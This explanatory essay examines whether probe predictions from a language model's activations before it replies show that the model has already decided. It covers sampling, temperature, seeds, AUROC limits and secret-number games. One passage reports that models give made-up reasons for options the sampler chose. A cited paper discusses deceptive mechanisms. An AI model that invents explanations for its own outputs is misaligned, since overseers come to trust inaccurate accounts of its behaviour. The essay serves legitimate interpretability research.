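# Whether Pre-Generation Predictability Shows That a Language Model Has Committed to a Decision

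## How a model's answer can be predicted before it writes anything

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time, computing at each step how likely every possible next piece is. While processing a prompt, it also computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, which anyone running the model on their own machines can record before the reply begins. Researchers have found that a simple classifier can often use these numbers alone to predict what the reply will contain, such as which option the model will pick in a multiple-choice test or whether it will refuse a request. Many of them say that the model had decided in advance. They may be right, but successful prediction alone doesn't establish this, and judging the claim requires knowing something about how a model produces a reply and what such a classifier does.

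### From the prompt to the first token

Language models work on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. To produce one token, the model performs a forward pass. It converts every token of the text so far into a vector (a list of numbers) and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the vectors, partly by mixing in information from earlier positions in the text. The revised vectors are the model's activations, or hidden states. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) studied GPT-J-6B, which has 28 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

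A model's activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the activations over a question cannot reflect reasoning that the model writes afterwards. They can still contain information about the answer. *MicroLens* (2026) uses a tool that translates activations into words on a question whose answer is Canberra. At the question mark, the tool ranks *Canberra* first from layer 25 of 34 onwards, long before the model writes *Australia* in its reasoning.

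At the last token of the prompt, all of the user's text is available and none of the reply exists. The activations at that token are the *prompt-final state*. For the model in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), this state is a table of 29 rows (the starting vector and the output of 28 layers) with 2,048 numbers in each. A matrix multiplication turns the last row into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the first token of the reply, which add up to one. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example in which the text "So long and thanks for" produces probabilities of 0.44 for *all*, 0.33 for *the*, 0.15 for *your* and 0.08 for *that*.

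The software that runs the model now picks one token, appends it to the text and starts another forward pass. If it picks *all*, the next distribution in the same example puts 0.77 on *the*. In *sampling*, the software draws the token at random according to the probabilities. The *temperature*, T, adjusts these probabilities before the draw by dividing every score by T, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to one. T = 0.5 sharpens the four probabilities above to 0.58, 0.33, 0.07 and 0.02, and T = 2 flattens them to 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches one. In *greedy decoding*, the software always picks the most probable token.

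*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a chain from token history to model state, token scores, token selection and next token. Everything up to the scores is fixed arithmetic, and chance enters only at selection. The same prompt therefore produces the same prompt-final state every time, and different replies to it diverge after that state. Real servers depart from this slightly. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, even greedy decoding gives varying replies on commercial services, mainly because the number of requests a server handles together affects the order in which it adds numbers, which changes the rounding. The differences are tiny at first, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a rounding difference in an early token can grow into a different line of reasoning.

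Researchers try to predict the *outcome* of the finished reply, such as a refusal, a tool call or a final answer. The *outcome probability* is the share of sampled replies to one prompt, at one temperature, that end in that outcome. Researchers estimate it by *resampling*, or generating many replies to the same prompt. It can differ a good deal from what a single greedy reply suggests. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small model with public weights, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash a car. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The greedy reply recommended walking, but only 17 of the 20 replies sampled at temperature 0.7 did.

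### Building and testing a probe

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations. For example, Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, built one using questions from eight multiple-choice datasets. They prompted Llama3.1-8B to explain its thinking before choosing an option, and for each question they stored the output of layer 18 of 32 at the prompt's final token, a colon. Then they let the model write its explanation and answer, labelled the question with the option it chose, and trained the probe to predict that label from the stored vector.

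One question is about osteoclasts, a kind of bone cell. The model's reply opens with "Osteoclasts are cells that", which fits either option, and names option B only at the end. The probe has to predict B from the model's activations at the colon before the reply. The label is the option the model chose, correct or not, so this kind of probe predicts the model's behaviour and may do so perfectly even on questions the model gets wrong.

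A common type of probe, logistic regression, multiplies each number in the vector h by a weight, adds up the products and squeezes the total into a value between 0 and 1:

ŷ = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until prompts that led to the outcome get values near 1 and the others get values near 0. With a few hundred prompts and thousands of numbers for each, some set of weights will nearly always fit the training prompts, even if the labels are random. So the probe has to be tested on prompts it wasn't trained on. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* also compresses each vector to 16 numbers before fitting, then trains on four fifths of the questions and tests on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every fifth has been tested. Ashok and May's probes beat chance on all eight of their datasets,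 though by varying margins. On ARC, a collection of school science questions, the probe correctly predicted the model's eventual answer 88% of the time.

Many studies report a probe's success as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt with the outcome gets a higher score from the probe than a randomly chosen prompt without it. Suppose a probe gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 to three prompts that led to a tool call, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two that did not. The tool-call prompt has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs (0.4 against 0.6 is the exception), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe can reach 1 even if its scores are very inaccurate as probabilities.

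An AUROC also needs a baseline for comparison. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe on the prompt-final state predicts whether a model's first attempt at a programming task will pass, with a mean AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gives 0.657, so some of the predictability is available without looking inside the model.

These results don't establish whether the model uses the information the probe detects, so researchers test this by *steering*. They add a direction v to the model's activations as it runs, h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength and v is often the average activation before one outcome minus the average before the other. If the replies shift towards the intended outcome, and shift less when researchers add an unrelated direction of the same size, then changing the activations along v can change the behaviour.

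### Two meanings of "before speaking"

Many current models write a long *chain of thought*, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer, and the services that offer them often hide some or all of it from the user. "Before the model speaks" can therefore mean either before the first reasoning token, where the prompt-final state is, or after the hidden reasoning but before the first word of the visible answer.

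The difference matters because the later state comes after all of the reasoning. If the model has just written that it ought to look up the forecast, a probe that then predicts a call to the weather service may be detecting that written conclusion. *Why2Speak* (2026) warns that activations from the end of the reasoning may hold information copied from the reasoning text, and so cannot show that the same information was there at the start.

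In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) show how much a probe's accuracy can depend on where it is applied. On an artificial reasoning puzzle, their probe identified the model's final answer about 18% of the time at the end of the prompt, no better than guessing, and it did no better halfway through the reasoning. One token before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, it was right 86% of the time. Reporting only the last figure, as a prediction made before the model answered, would mislead readers, because a claim that a model decided before it reasoned needs evidence from before the reasoning.

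### From prediction to decision

Papers in this literature often describe models in terms that imply choice. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treats probe predictions that beat a baseline as proof of "response planning". *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) asks whether reasoning models "decide first and then think". *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses the term "pre-committed answer" for an answer that is already fixed when the chain of thought begins.

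Other researchers use "planning" and "commitment" in different senses. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say a model is planning only if an internal representation causes a particular later word and also shapes the text leading up to it, as when a representation of *accountant* makes the model write *an* instead of *a*. This is a much stricter test than a successful probe. The rhyming experiment in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) comes closer to meeting it. When researchers removed the concept "rabbit" from the model's state before the second line of a couplet, the model wrote a different line, ending in *habit*. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, say a model commits when its preference among the possible answers stops switching and is strong enough to pass a threshold. This definition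 is based on probabilities and doesn't involve intention in the ordinary sense.

Behind the varying words there is often one line of thought, which seldom appears in full. Spelled out, it runs as follows.

1. A probe on the prompt-final state predicts the outcome.
2. So the state contains the outcome.
3. A state that contains an outcome in advance and brings it about is a decision.
4. So the model decided before generating.

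The opening claim is a measurement, and in many studies a solid one, but the word "contains" is ambiguous. A prompt-final state might contain the outcome only in the weak sense that the outcome can be predicted from it. In the same sense, a pupil's marks in March contain the result of the June exam, because a teacher can use them to predict it, but the pupil still has to take the exam. Han and colleagues add a complication for probes that read the state in the middle of the reasoning. Such a probe may succeed because the model is about to write the name of a candidate answer, whether or not it will end up choosing that candidate.

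The definition of a decision also requires the state to cause the outcome. Probes don't measure causation, so several of these studies also use steering. But a state can both predict and help cause an outcome without being a decision, which the definition doesn't account for. Thirst, for example, predicts that someone will order a drink and helps cause the order, but being thirsty is not the same as having decided to order.

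A small example shows what is at stake. A model has access to a weather service, and a user asks whether to take an umbrella to Lisbon tomorrow. The probe predicts a tool call from the prompt-final state, and a few hundred tokens later the call comes. At least three different states of affairs would produce this result:

- The state is a fixed intention: it has closed the question of whether to call the service, and the reasoning that follows works towards the call and resists reopening the matter.
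- The state sets up a biased distribution, in which perhaps 90 of 100 sampled replies would include a call and the draw of the tokens determines whether this one does.
- The probe has detected a feature of the prompt, namely that it mentions tomorrow's weather and lists a weather service, which usually went with a call in the probe's training data, whether or not the model has settled anything.

We would expect a high AUROC in each case. The cases can also overlap, since the mention of the weather may be what makes a call likely.

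## A fixed outcome and a biased distribution

The model in the umbrella example might only be biased towards calling the weather service, and do so in 90 of 100 sampled replies. All 100 replies would share the same prompt-final state, so even the best probe on that state would give them all the same score and be wrong about some of them.

### The most a probe can recover

Let x be the prompt and h its prompt-final state. The model computes h from x alone, so h = f(x). Let Y be 1 if the reply has the outcome and 0 if it doesn't. Y depends on the prompt and on the sampler's random draws, U, so Y = g(x, U). The draws come later and are independent of x and h. For anyone who already has the prompt, the state therefore adds no information about Y:

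P(Y = 1 | x, h) = P(Y = 1 | x) = p(x).

Here p(x) is the outcome probability for that prompt. The best possible probe would output p(x). Most probes do worse, partly because they read only one layer at one position, whereas the model also uses its activations at earlier tokens of the prompt when it writes the reply.

This puts a ceiling on accuracy. If p is 0.9, the best guess is that the outcome will occur, and if p is 0.1, the best guess is that it won't. Either guess is right 90% of the time. In general the best guess is right with probability max(p, 1 − p), so over a set of prompts

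highest possible accuracy = E[max(p(x), 1 − p(x))],

where E is the average over prompts. If half the prompts have p = 1 and half have p = 0.5, no probe can be right more than 75% of the time.

The variance of the outcome splits along the same line. For a single prompt, Y behaves like the toss of a biased coin, with variance p(1 − p). The law of total variance adds the average of these to the variance of p from prompt to prompt:

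Var(Y) = Var(p(x)) + E[p(x)(1 − p(x))].

The first term comes from differences between prompts, and a probe can account for it. The second comes from the draws. A probe that outputs q(x) has a mean squared error of E[p(1 − p)] + E[(p − q)²], and a better probe can reduce only E[(p − q)²].

The same reasoning applies to numerical outcomes, such as reply length. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Prefill-Based Decoding Length Prediction*, sampled 200 replies to each of 300 prompts from Qwen3-32B. The replies averaged about 900 tokens, and the standard deviation for a single prompt averaged 162 tokens. If lengths follow a bell curve, even a perfect predictor misses by 0.80 standard deviations on average. A small neural network predicted length from the prompt's activations, and its error rose by 0.77 tokens for each extra token of standard deviation, almost matching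 the 0.80 expected of a perfect predictor. More elaborate probes came close to the same limit.

In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) found something similar with a simpler, linear probe. They ask whether a model commits to a course of action before it responds, and use reply length as a measurable stand-in. On school maths problems, ten replies by Llama-3.1-8B to the same prompt typically differed from their median by 30 to 35 tokens, and the probe's error was 1.22 to 1.41 times that spread. So the probe predicts length well, but part of its error arises because the length isn't yet fixed at the end of the prompt.

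### Two populations with the same scores

A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether its errors come from the probe or from random sampling of the model's output. For example, a probe could be 90% accurate on either of two hypothetical populations of prompts. In population A, half the prompts have a 0.9 probability of producing a given outcome and half have a 0.1 probability, and the probe estimates these probabilities perfectly. In population B, every prompt has a fixed outcome, half one way and half the other, and the probe misclassifies 10% of each class.

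| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome probabilities | 0.9 or 0.1 | 1 or 0 |
| Accuracy of the probe | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Var(p) | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| E[p(1 − p)] | 0.09 | 0 |
| Two replies to one prompt agree | 82% | 100% |

The AUROC is 0.90 in both populations. A prompt whose reply had the outcome gets the high score 90% of the time, and a prompt whose reply lacked it gets the low score 90% of the time. A random pair with one prompt of each kind is therefore in the right order with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and tied with probability 0.18. Ties count half, which gives 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

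No other statistic that uses only one reply per prompt can tell the two populations apart, because they produce the same data. In both, half the prompts get the high score, and the outcome occurs for 90% of high-scoring prompts and 10% of low-scoring ones. Yet a better probe could reach 100% accuracy only in B.

Sampling a second reply to each prompt distinguishes A from B. Two replies agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 for every prompt in A and 1 for every prompt in B. Across prompts, the expected rate of disagreement is 2E[p(1 − p)], so two replies per prompt are enough to estimate how much of the variance comes from the draws.

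*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case close to Population A, in which the same AI agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores each attempt by its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.900 over the 20 attempts. Within either task its AUROC is 0.500, because it gives all ten attempts the same score.

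*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) proves more generally that any score that depends only on the question has an AUROC of exactly one half among attempts at the same question, because every comparison is a tie. A probe on the prompt-final state produces such a score. If the researchers collected only one reply per prompt, there are no attempts at the same question to compare, so the AUROC reflects only differences between prompts.

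Once the model has written a few tokens, its activations depend on the draws, so a probe could in principle pick out the replies that will go wrong, but at first it mostly can't. Bulut applied a probe to a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model after four tokens of its reply to a maths problem. The probe predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.849 across problems, but only 0.496 among replies to the same problem, measured on the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) also reports a sharp drop when the comparison is within a question. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found averages of about 0.51 for probes on programming agents that had taken between one and ten turns.

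Three of Bulut's problems were exceptions, with rare failures that were recognisable almost immediately. On two of these, the failing replies were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning. All these studies predict whether the model succeeds. A refusal or a tool call may become recognisable sooner, since the opening words of a reply often show whether the model is refusing or calling a tool.

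### How often real outcomes flip

Repeated runs suggest that real models fall between the two populations. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, at a temperature of 0.3 where the provider allowed it. The share of the outcome's variance that lies between problems, Var(p)/Var(Y), is 0.64 in population A and 1 in population B. In the paper, the median model had a share of 0.744, and the range was 0.59 to 0.95. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems, so most outcomes were close to fixed and the uncertainty was concentrated in a minority of problems.

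Refusals follow a similar pattern. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature 1, between 12.6% and 23.6% of the requests received replies with different labels under different seeds. Instability also varied widely by topic. Counting a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies shared a label, 89% of the copyright requests to Llama 3.1 8B were unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

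For the same model, a single reply at temperature 1 matched the verdict from many replies 90.3% of the time. This is roughly the accuracy ceiling from the formula above, since the best guess for any prompt is its most common label. A probe that predicted this model's sampled refusals with 90% accuracy would have almost no room to improve.

Even at temperature 0, between 4.9% and 12.0% of prompts flipped, depending on the model. Larsen attributes this to rounding differences on the GPUs and to inconsistent labels from the judge. At least 9 of the 81 flips for one model came from the judge alone.

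Flip rates from a few replies tend to understate how many prompts lack a fixed outcome. If one of two outcomes has probability p, the chance that r replies include both is 1 − p^r − (1 − p)^r. For p = 0.9, that is 41% with five replies and 65% with ten, so the outcome can easily look fixed when it isn't. In a study by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, agents made ten attempts at each of 500 programming tasks. One model had mixed results on 41% of the tasks and another on 35%.

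Mixed results also do not always disappear with more sampling. Bulut took 148 cases in which a model had succeeded on one to three of four attempts and ran each four more times. In 55 of them, the model succeeded on three to five of the eight total attempts. For prompts like these, it is hard to argue that the model had decided at any point before the reply, even though a probe might predict the odds of success very well.

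### One state at several temperatures

Larsen's flip rates generally rise with temperature, but temperature only rescales the scores and doesn't change the prompt-final state. If a state has only two serious candidates for the next token and one scores 2 higher than the other, the favoured token has probability σ(2/T), where σ is the logistic function and T is the temperature. That probability is 0.73 at T = 2, 0.88 at T = 1, 0.98 at T = 0.5 and 1 under greedy decoding. Two draws from this state would agree 61%, 79%, 96% and 100% of the time, respectively.

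If the gap in scores were 0.02 instead of 2, greedy decoding would still choose the higher-scoring option with probability 1, but sampling at T = 1 would choose it with probability 0.505. The certainty of a greedy choice therefore does not show how strongly the scores favoured it.

Greedy decoding can produce the less likely outcome over a whole reply. Suppose the first token has three possible values, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first value always leads to a refusal, and the other two always lead to compliance. Greedy decoding then refuses every time, while sampling at T = 1 complies 60% of the time. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes cases of this kind, in which a model's greedy answer is wrong although many of its sampled answers are right.

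One view is that the model is no more decided at T = 0.5 than at T = 2, because its activations and scores are identical at both temperatures. On this view, the scores express a preference and its strength, and the temperature determines how reliably the output follows that preference. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* takes this view when discussing lies. If the scores favour the truth but the sampler draws a false statement, it would be a mistake to conclude that the model preferred the falsehood. The paper also treats greedy decoding as a fixed rule applied to the scores, not as a further choice by the model.

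The other answer is that decidedness is a property of the model and the sampler together. The model only produces scores, so an outcome such as a tool call has no probability until someone specifies how those scores are turned into tokens. Users also only interact with the two together. If a company runs its assistant at a temperature where it refuses a request every time, the refusal is settled in practice.

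Much of this disagreement goes away once "decided" is clearly defined. Whether an outcome is settled depends on both the model and the sampler, so any claim that it is settled should state the temperature. An intention is harder to attribute to the two together. Lowering the temperature after the forward pass can make an outcome certain, but it would be strange if this gave the model an intention it lacked a moment earlier. An outcome that stays the same at every commonly used temperature is better evidence about the model than one that holds only under greedy decoding, though a very strong bias would also produce it.

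### A fixed seed determines the outcome

There is another way to make a sampled reply certain, which is to fix the random numbers. The Gumbel-max trick makes their role explicit. For each token v in the vocabulary, the software draws a random number g_v from a particular bell-like distribution, the Gumbel distribution. It adds this to the token's score ℓ_v, divided by the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total:

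next token = argmax over v of (ℓ_v / T + g_v).

This gives every token exactly the same probability as under ordinary sampling. In the two-token example at T = 1, the less favoured token is chosen only if its random number exceeds the other's by more than 2, which happens 12% of the time.

The software could draw all the random numbers for a reply before the model reads the prompt. Setting a seed, the number that starts a random number generator, has the same effect because it fixes every later draw. Apart from rounding differences, the prompt and the seed then determine the whole reply, so anyone who had both could work out in advance whether the model would call the weather service.

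The outcome is determined in this case, but the model hasn't decided it. The model's state at the end of the prompt is the same under every seed, including seeds that lead to the opposite outcome, so the outcome is settled by the seed, which lies outside the model. Similarly, the order of a shuffled deck fixes which card comes next, even though no player chose that card.

Several researchers have used this separation. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) treats the random numbers as independent causes alongside the model, so that one can work out what the reply would have been if an earlier token had been different and the random numbers the same. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) gives a method for working backwards from a finished text to random numbers that could have produced it. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) stores the random numbers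 behind one text and reuses them with a changed prompt, which keeps the new text close to the old one. The same technique would suit studies of early commitment, since researchers could change the model's state while keeping the random numbers fixed.

Reusing one seed for every prompt can also distort a probing experiment. The accuracy ceiling assumes fresh random draws for each prompt, but with a shared seed every prompt gets the same random numbers, and a probe can learn their effect. In the two-token example, the favoured token then wins whenever its lead in score exceeds a fixed threshold. A probe that can read the lead could predict the token perfectly, even on new prompts run with the same seed, although a fresh seed would make the outcome uncertain again.

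There is evidence that shared seeds leave such traces. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) had models answer sets of multiple-choice questions many times. When every answer had its own seed, he detected no tendency for groups of questions to be right or wrong together. When all the questions in one pass shared a seed, clear groups appeared, and in one model the questions were grouped largely by the letter of the correct option. A random draw that favoured "B" at a given step favoured it in every question where the model gave its answer at that step.

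### Emergent Response Planning and its greedy labels

These points apply to *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, one of the broadest studies of prompt-final states. Dong and colleagues trained probes to predict six properties of a reply from the activations over the prompt.

| Property of the reply | Task | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | Follow an instruction | UltraChat, AlpacaEval |
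| Number of reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem | GSM8K, MATH |
| Which kind of animal appears | Continue a story | TinyStories, ROCStories |
| Which option the model picks | Explain, then answer | CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA |
| Whether the answer is correct | Analyse, then answer | MedMCQA, ARC-Challenge |
| Whether the model's stance on a claim matches the facts | Discuss, then agree or disagree | CREAK, FEVER |

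The researchers chose properties of the reply that its first token doesn't reveal. For each prompt, they stored the activations, had the model write one greedy reply and derived the label from that reply. The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer. The main experiments covered four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and their four base models.

The probes beat chance on all six tasks. For length and number of steps, the predictions correlated strongly with the true values in the chat models and more weakly in the base models. Probes trained on one dataset of a pair also worked on the other, though less accurately, so they had learned more than patterns specific to one dataset. Larger models in the same family were generally easier to predict. When the models themselves were asked to estimate the length of their replies, the base models' estimates had almost no correlation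 with the real lengths, and the chat models' estimates were only slightly better.

The paper concludes from these results that models plan at least part of their replies as soon as they have read the prompt. It counts any successful probe prediction as planning, so commitment in this study means that a probe can predict the outcome. The experiments don't show that the outcome is settled, because the labels come from greedy decoding, which gives every prompt an outcome probability of 0 or 1. The data will look like population B whatever the model would do under sampling. In one of the paper's examples, a story that begins with a car named Dependable continues with a chatty parrot. If that is the greedy continuation, the label will be the same whether the parrot would appear in 95% of sampled stories or in 30%.

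The paper discusses this problem in section 6.1, arguing that the greedy reply approximates what sampling produces on average, because it reflects the model's most probable output. That may often be true, but the refusal example showed that choosing the most probable token at every step needn't lead to the most probable outcome. For future work, the paper suggests either averaging the property over perhaps ten sampled replies or training the probe to predict the whole distribution of labels.

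They also applied the probes at later points in the reply. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end, which they interpret as an initial plan, a stretch of more local writing and a final return to the plan. But the labels come from greedy decoding, which makes the outcome equally certain at every point, so the dip can't mean that the outcome became less settled. It may only mean that a probe trained on prompts works less well on activations from the middle of a reply.

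Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tried something close to the first remedy in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, with answering correctly as the outcome. They sampled 50 replies per question from smaller models and 5 from the larger GPT-OSS-20B, and trained linear probes to predict the share that were correct. On competition maths problems, the rank correlation between predicted and actual success rates was 0.64 for two Qwen maths models. For GPT-OSS-20B it fell from 0.58 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.40 at the highest. A baseline using only the words of the question reached 0.47 for the Qwen models and between 0.25 and 0.42 for GPT-OSS-20B. The activations therefore contain information about the odds of success beyond what this baseline captures, but the probes fall well short of recovering p(x). Some of the shortfall comes from noise in the labels, because with five replies, a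 question whose true success rate is 0.5 has a measured rate that is typically off by about 0.2.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also compared greedy labels with the majority answer among five samples. They say that greedy outcomes are generally easier to predict, probably because the labels are less noisy, but their results for maths are mixed. The AUROC was higher with greedy labels for one model (0.84 against 0.76), almost equal for the second (0.79 against 0.80) and much lower for the third (0.68 against 0.85). A majority vote also removes much of the noise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sampling.

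### Why greedy rollouts can't date a commitment

One way to try to find when a model commits to an answer is to cut a finished reply after 10, 50 and 100 tokens, let the model continue from each cut, and look for the point after which the final answer no longer changes. If the original reply and the continuations all use greedy decoding, the answer never changes. At each cut the model has the same text as before, so it computes the same scores and the software picks the same next token. This repeats at every later step until the reply ends.

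Zhang and colleagues call such rollouts tautological for this reason. The constant answer would appear with any model and any prompt, even one where two answers were almost tied until the last line. If it were evidence of commitment, every greedy reply would count as decided at its first token.

Sampling the continuations avoids the problem, because the share that ends in each answer can change from one cut to the next. Zhang and colleagues use a different measure, which works even along a greedy reply. At each point, they compute the model's probability for a set of continuations that state "yes" and for a set that state "no", then take the logarithm of the ratio. Zero means the two sets are equally probable. Their usual threshold for commitment is 2 in either direction, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88, as in the two-token example at T = 1.

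This measure can rise, fall or change sign while the greedy reply stays the same, so a stable value is informative. It captures the current answer, the one the model would give if it had to answer at that point, which can differ from the answer it would reach after more reasoning. The main experiments also follow a single greedy reply to each prompt. The paper leaves to future work whether other replies sampled from the same prompt would settle on the same answer.

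## Whether a model can hold a choice it has not written

A model can appear to have chosen its current answer earlier, and its output may even include that claim. The secret-number game is a simple test of such claims. A user tells a model to choose a number silently, the model replies only "DONE", and some turns later the user asks for the number. The game tests whether a model that answers 7 had already chosen 7 when it wrote "DONE".

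### The argument from identical text

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Yakov Shkolnikov argues that the later answer cannot reveal a choice made in that particular run:

1. Every run has the same text up to "DONE", and therefore the same state.
2. Suppose the user now asks for the number, and the model says 3 in one run and 7 in another.
3. The runs were identical until the software drew the answer, so they can't have contained different choices.

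Greedy decoding would give the same number every time, but that wouldn't show an earlier choice either. The question adds tokens to the text, so the model computes a new state before answering, and the preference for 7 may first arise in that state. Shkolnikov uses *deferred commitment* for the mistake of treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the choice already existed. Commitment here means that a particular option is already fixed in the model's state, which doesn't require an intention.

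The model cannot use its key-value cache to store the number independently of the text. This cache holds intermediate results for every earlier token while the model runs. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, point out that the model computes the cache from the tokens and its fixed weights. Sampling affects the cache only through the tokens it adds to the text, so identical text gives an identical cache.

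Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) made a similar point in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* about twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other asks yes-or-no questions. They argue that a chatbot told to think of an object makes up each answer to fit the earlier ones without first picking one, so every object that still fits remains possible. Anyone with a "regenerate" button can test this by asking for the object at the end and then regenerating the reply. The chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which would be hard to explain if it had settled on one at the start.

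They take the same view of the characters that chatbots play. Unlike an actor, who studies a part in advance, a chatbot starts with a range of possible characters that narrows as the conversation goes on.

### One number for every run

The argument rules out a *run-specific* choice, one that differs between runs with the same text, but not a *prompt-specific* choice, which is the same in every run of a given prompt. The model's state at "DONE" might already favour 7 so strongly that the model would name 7 however the user asked. With the options in another order, it might favour 4 just as strongly. A researcher who shuffled the list before each game would then see the secret vary between games, even though the prompt determined it in each one.

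All replies to a prompt share one prompt-final state, so any choice that a probe finds there must be specific to the prompt, not to an individual reply. The argument from identical text therefore refutes a claim that a model decided early only if the claim is that different replies to one prompt carry out different early decisions.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested whether 17 models could hold a number they had not written. They told each model to think of an integer from 1 to 10, inserted a scripted reply saying that it had, and asked whether it was a particular number. They did this in 200 separate runs for each of the ten numbers. If a model holds a number and answers honestly, its rates of saying yes to the ten numbers should add up to 1, whether the number varies between runs or is fixed by the prompt.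 Eleven of the models said no almost every time, so their totals were below 0.05.

Three models came within 0.2 of the right total of 1, but this is weak evidence that they had chosen a number, because a model that said yes to each of the ten numbers a tenth of the time would also score 1. One of the three, a version of GPT-4o, scored 1.09 with ten numbers to choose from, but 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty, so its score with ten looks like a coincidence.

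The same version of GPT-4o still came close to a prompt-specific choice. When asked whether the number was 7, it said yes 60.5% of the time at temperature 1 and 89.5% at temperature 0.1. People also tend to pick 7 when asked for a number, and Huang and colleagues think the models learned this habit from human data. But the model's yes may only reflect how plausible 7 sounds once the user has mentioned it. To show a prompt-specific choice, researchers would need evidence that the model's state favoured 7 before the user asked about it.

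### Putting the choice into the text

Shkolnikov also tested whether a model that has made a choice can keep to it. The experiments used two public-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt listed ten numbered options and ended with "Secretly choose one of them. Do not reveal it. Respond only with DONE." The test software filled in "DONE" as the model's reply, then added five yes-or-no questions with scripted answers. At six points in this exchange, the software saved the model's state and branched from it to ask, for example, which option the model had chosen. It recorded the probability of each option instead of sampling a reply.

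When the text contained no choice, the models spread their answers across the ten options. In another version, the system prompt included the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", and the models gave option 8 about 99.9% of the probability. When asked for the value listed under the chosen option instead of its number, both models answered correctly in all 160 cases. In a third version, the software sampled an option and added it to the text, and the models' later preference matched it in about 99% of branches.

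Once an option was in the text, the models also gave reasons for choosing it, even though only the sampler had made the choice. When the system prompt supplied both a choice and a reason, they repeated that reason.

These results show that the models can read back a written secret, but not that a model can hold one without writing it down. They do make it unlikely that forgetting or a confusing question caused the scattered answers, since the same questions worked well when the secret was written down.

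The experiments were partly a response to *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's game, a model secretly picks one of ten listed numbers and a second model asks yes-or-no questions. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation, asked in the copy which number the model had selected, and treated the answer as the model's internal belief. Even at temperature 0, the named number changed on 17% of turns for Seed-1.6, 38% for DeepSeek-v3.1, 43% for GPT-4o and 100% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nearly every game had at least one change, and the researchers concluded that the models' hidden goals drift.

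Shkolnikov objects that each question shows only which answer the model favours after reading that question. Every turn adds text that puts the model in a new state, so its answer can change without any earlier belief having changed. In the replication, answers drifted in much the same way when the text contained no choice, and drift fell to essentially zero when the text contained one.

Despite this criticism, Luo and colleagues were right that models don't keep to one target unless it is in the text. But drift implies an original target, and their method doesn't show that there was one. At most, the first answer at temperature 0 might have reflected a preference specific to that prompt, which was displaced in later turns.

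### Consistent answers without a secret

A model can avoid contradicting itself without having chosen anything. Kocakir and Ugurdag showed this with bulls and cows, a game in which one player tries to guess a number with five different digits. After each guess, the host says how many digits are in the right place and how many are in the number but in the wrong place.

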